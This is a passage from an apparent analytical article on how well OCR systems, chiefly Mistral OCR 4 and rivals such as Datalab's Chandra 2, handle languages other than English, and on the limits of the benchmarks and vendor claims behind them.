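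Those rates measure agreement with a transcription by one of Google's Gemini models, because most of the pages had no human transcription. As in the auction-catalogue test, systems that make the same mistakes as the model that wrote the reference can score better. The researchers warn against treating the results as certified accuracy.

Their work on mathematics is useful for checking OCR 4 in Arabic. They found that a page could score nearly perfectly even though the system had replaced an Arabic variable or rewritten Eastern Arabic digits in Western form. Changing "٣" to "3" keeps the value and may help a search engine, but it isn't a faithful copy of the page. Buyers would have to decide which result they want before counting errors.

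The quality of bounding boxes can also vary by language. Alsubhi and colleagues graded the boxes that five systems drew around lines of text. Tesseract, a long-established OCR program, had no poor results on 34 English pages but did poorly on six of the 14 Arabic and French pages. The researchers had picked harder pages in Arabic and French, so language may not be the only cause. Mistral promotes bounding boxes and language coverage as two of OCR 4's main advantages, but it has published no figures on how well the boxes work in different languages.

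The tables in PulseBench-Tab cover nine languages, but the published scores for Mistral's models combine all nine. LlamaIndex gives some results by language for OCRia-1, which scored 0.70 to 0.77 on Arabic, Greek and Korean tables and 0.86 to 0.90 on French, Chinese, Spanish, Russian and English ones. OCR 4's combined score does not show whether its accuracy varies in the same way.

### What rivals claim and publish

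Qianfan-OCR's developers claim support for 192 languages, compared with Mistral's 170, and Datalab's smaller Surya OCR 2 covers 91. A model that supports more languages isn't necessarily more accurate, since Qianfan-OCR had the lowest PureDocBench scores of the four rivals closest to OCR 4.

Datalab is much more open about Chandra 2's language support than Mistral is about OCR 4's. It claims support for more than 90 languages, publishes a score for each of the common ones and links to results for 90. Some of the results are unflattering. Chandra 2 scored 68.4% in Arabic, 16 points behind Gemini 2.5 Flash, and did worse than its predecessor in Russian and Javanese. A company with Arabic documents can see from these scores that it should try another model first.

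Publishing every score also lets outsiders check an average for mistakes, which nobody outside Mistral can do with the .98. Datalab says its table covers 43 languages and reports an average of 77.8% for Chandra 2. The table has only 42 rows, apparently because English is missing, and Chandra 2's scores average 80.4%. Even an English score of zero would lower that only to 78.5%, so the published average must be wrong or come from a different set of results.

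Datalab's test also has limits. The company designed it, saying that no good public benchmark for multilingual OCR existed. The table doesn't give the number of pages for each language, so a difference of a few points between two languages may mean nothing.

LandingAI, another seller of document-parsing software, sorts its languages by level of support instead of scoring them. It lists 11 languages, including English, Chinese, Japanese and Russian, under "strong support". Arabic, Hindi, Hebrew and Greek are among those with moderate support, where results depend on the font and the clarity of the page. Bengali, Gujarati, Malayalam, Tamil and Telugu, all of which are in Mistral's specialized group, have only basic support, and LandingAI warns that its software may have trouble with their scripts. These labels are crude, but unlike a single count of languages, they give a customer with Tamil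 documents a reason to be careful.

Mistral could publish something similar for OCR 4.1 without spending much on computing. At the list price of $4 per 1,000 pages, running 50 pages in each of 170 languages would cost $34. Finding people who can transcribe and check pages in all of those languages would be the expensive part.
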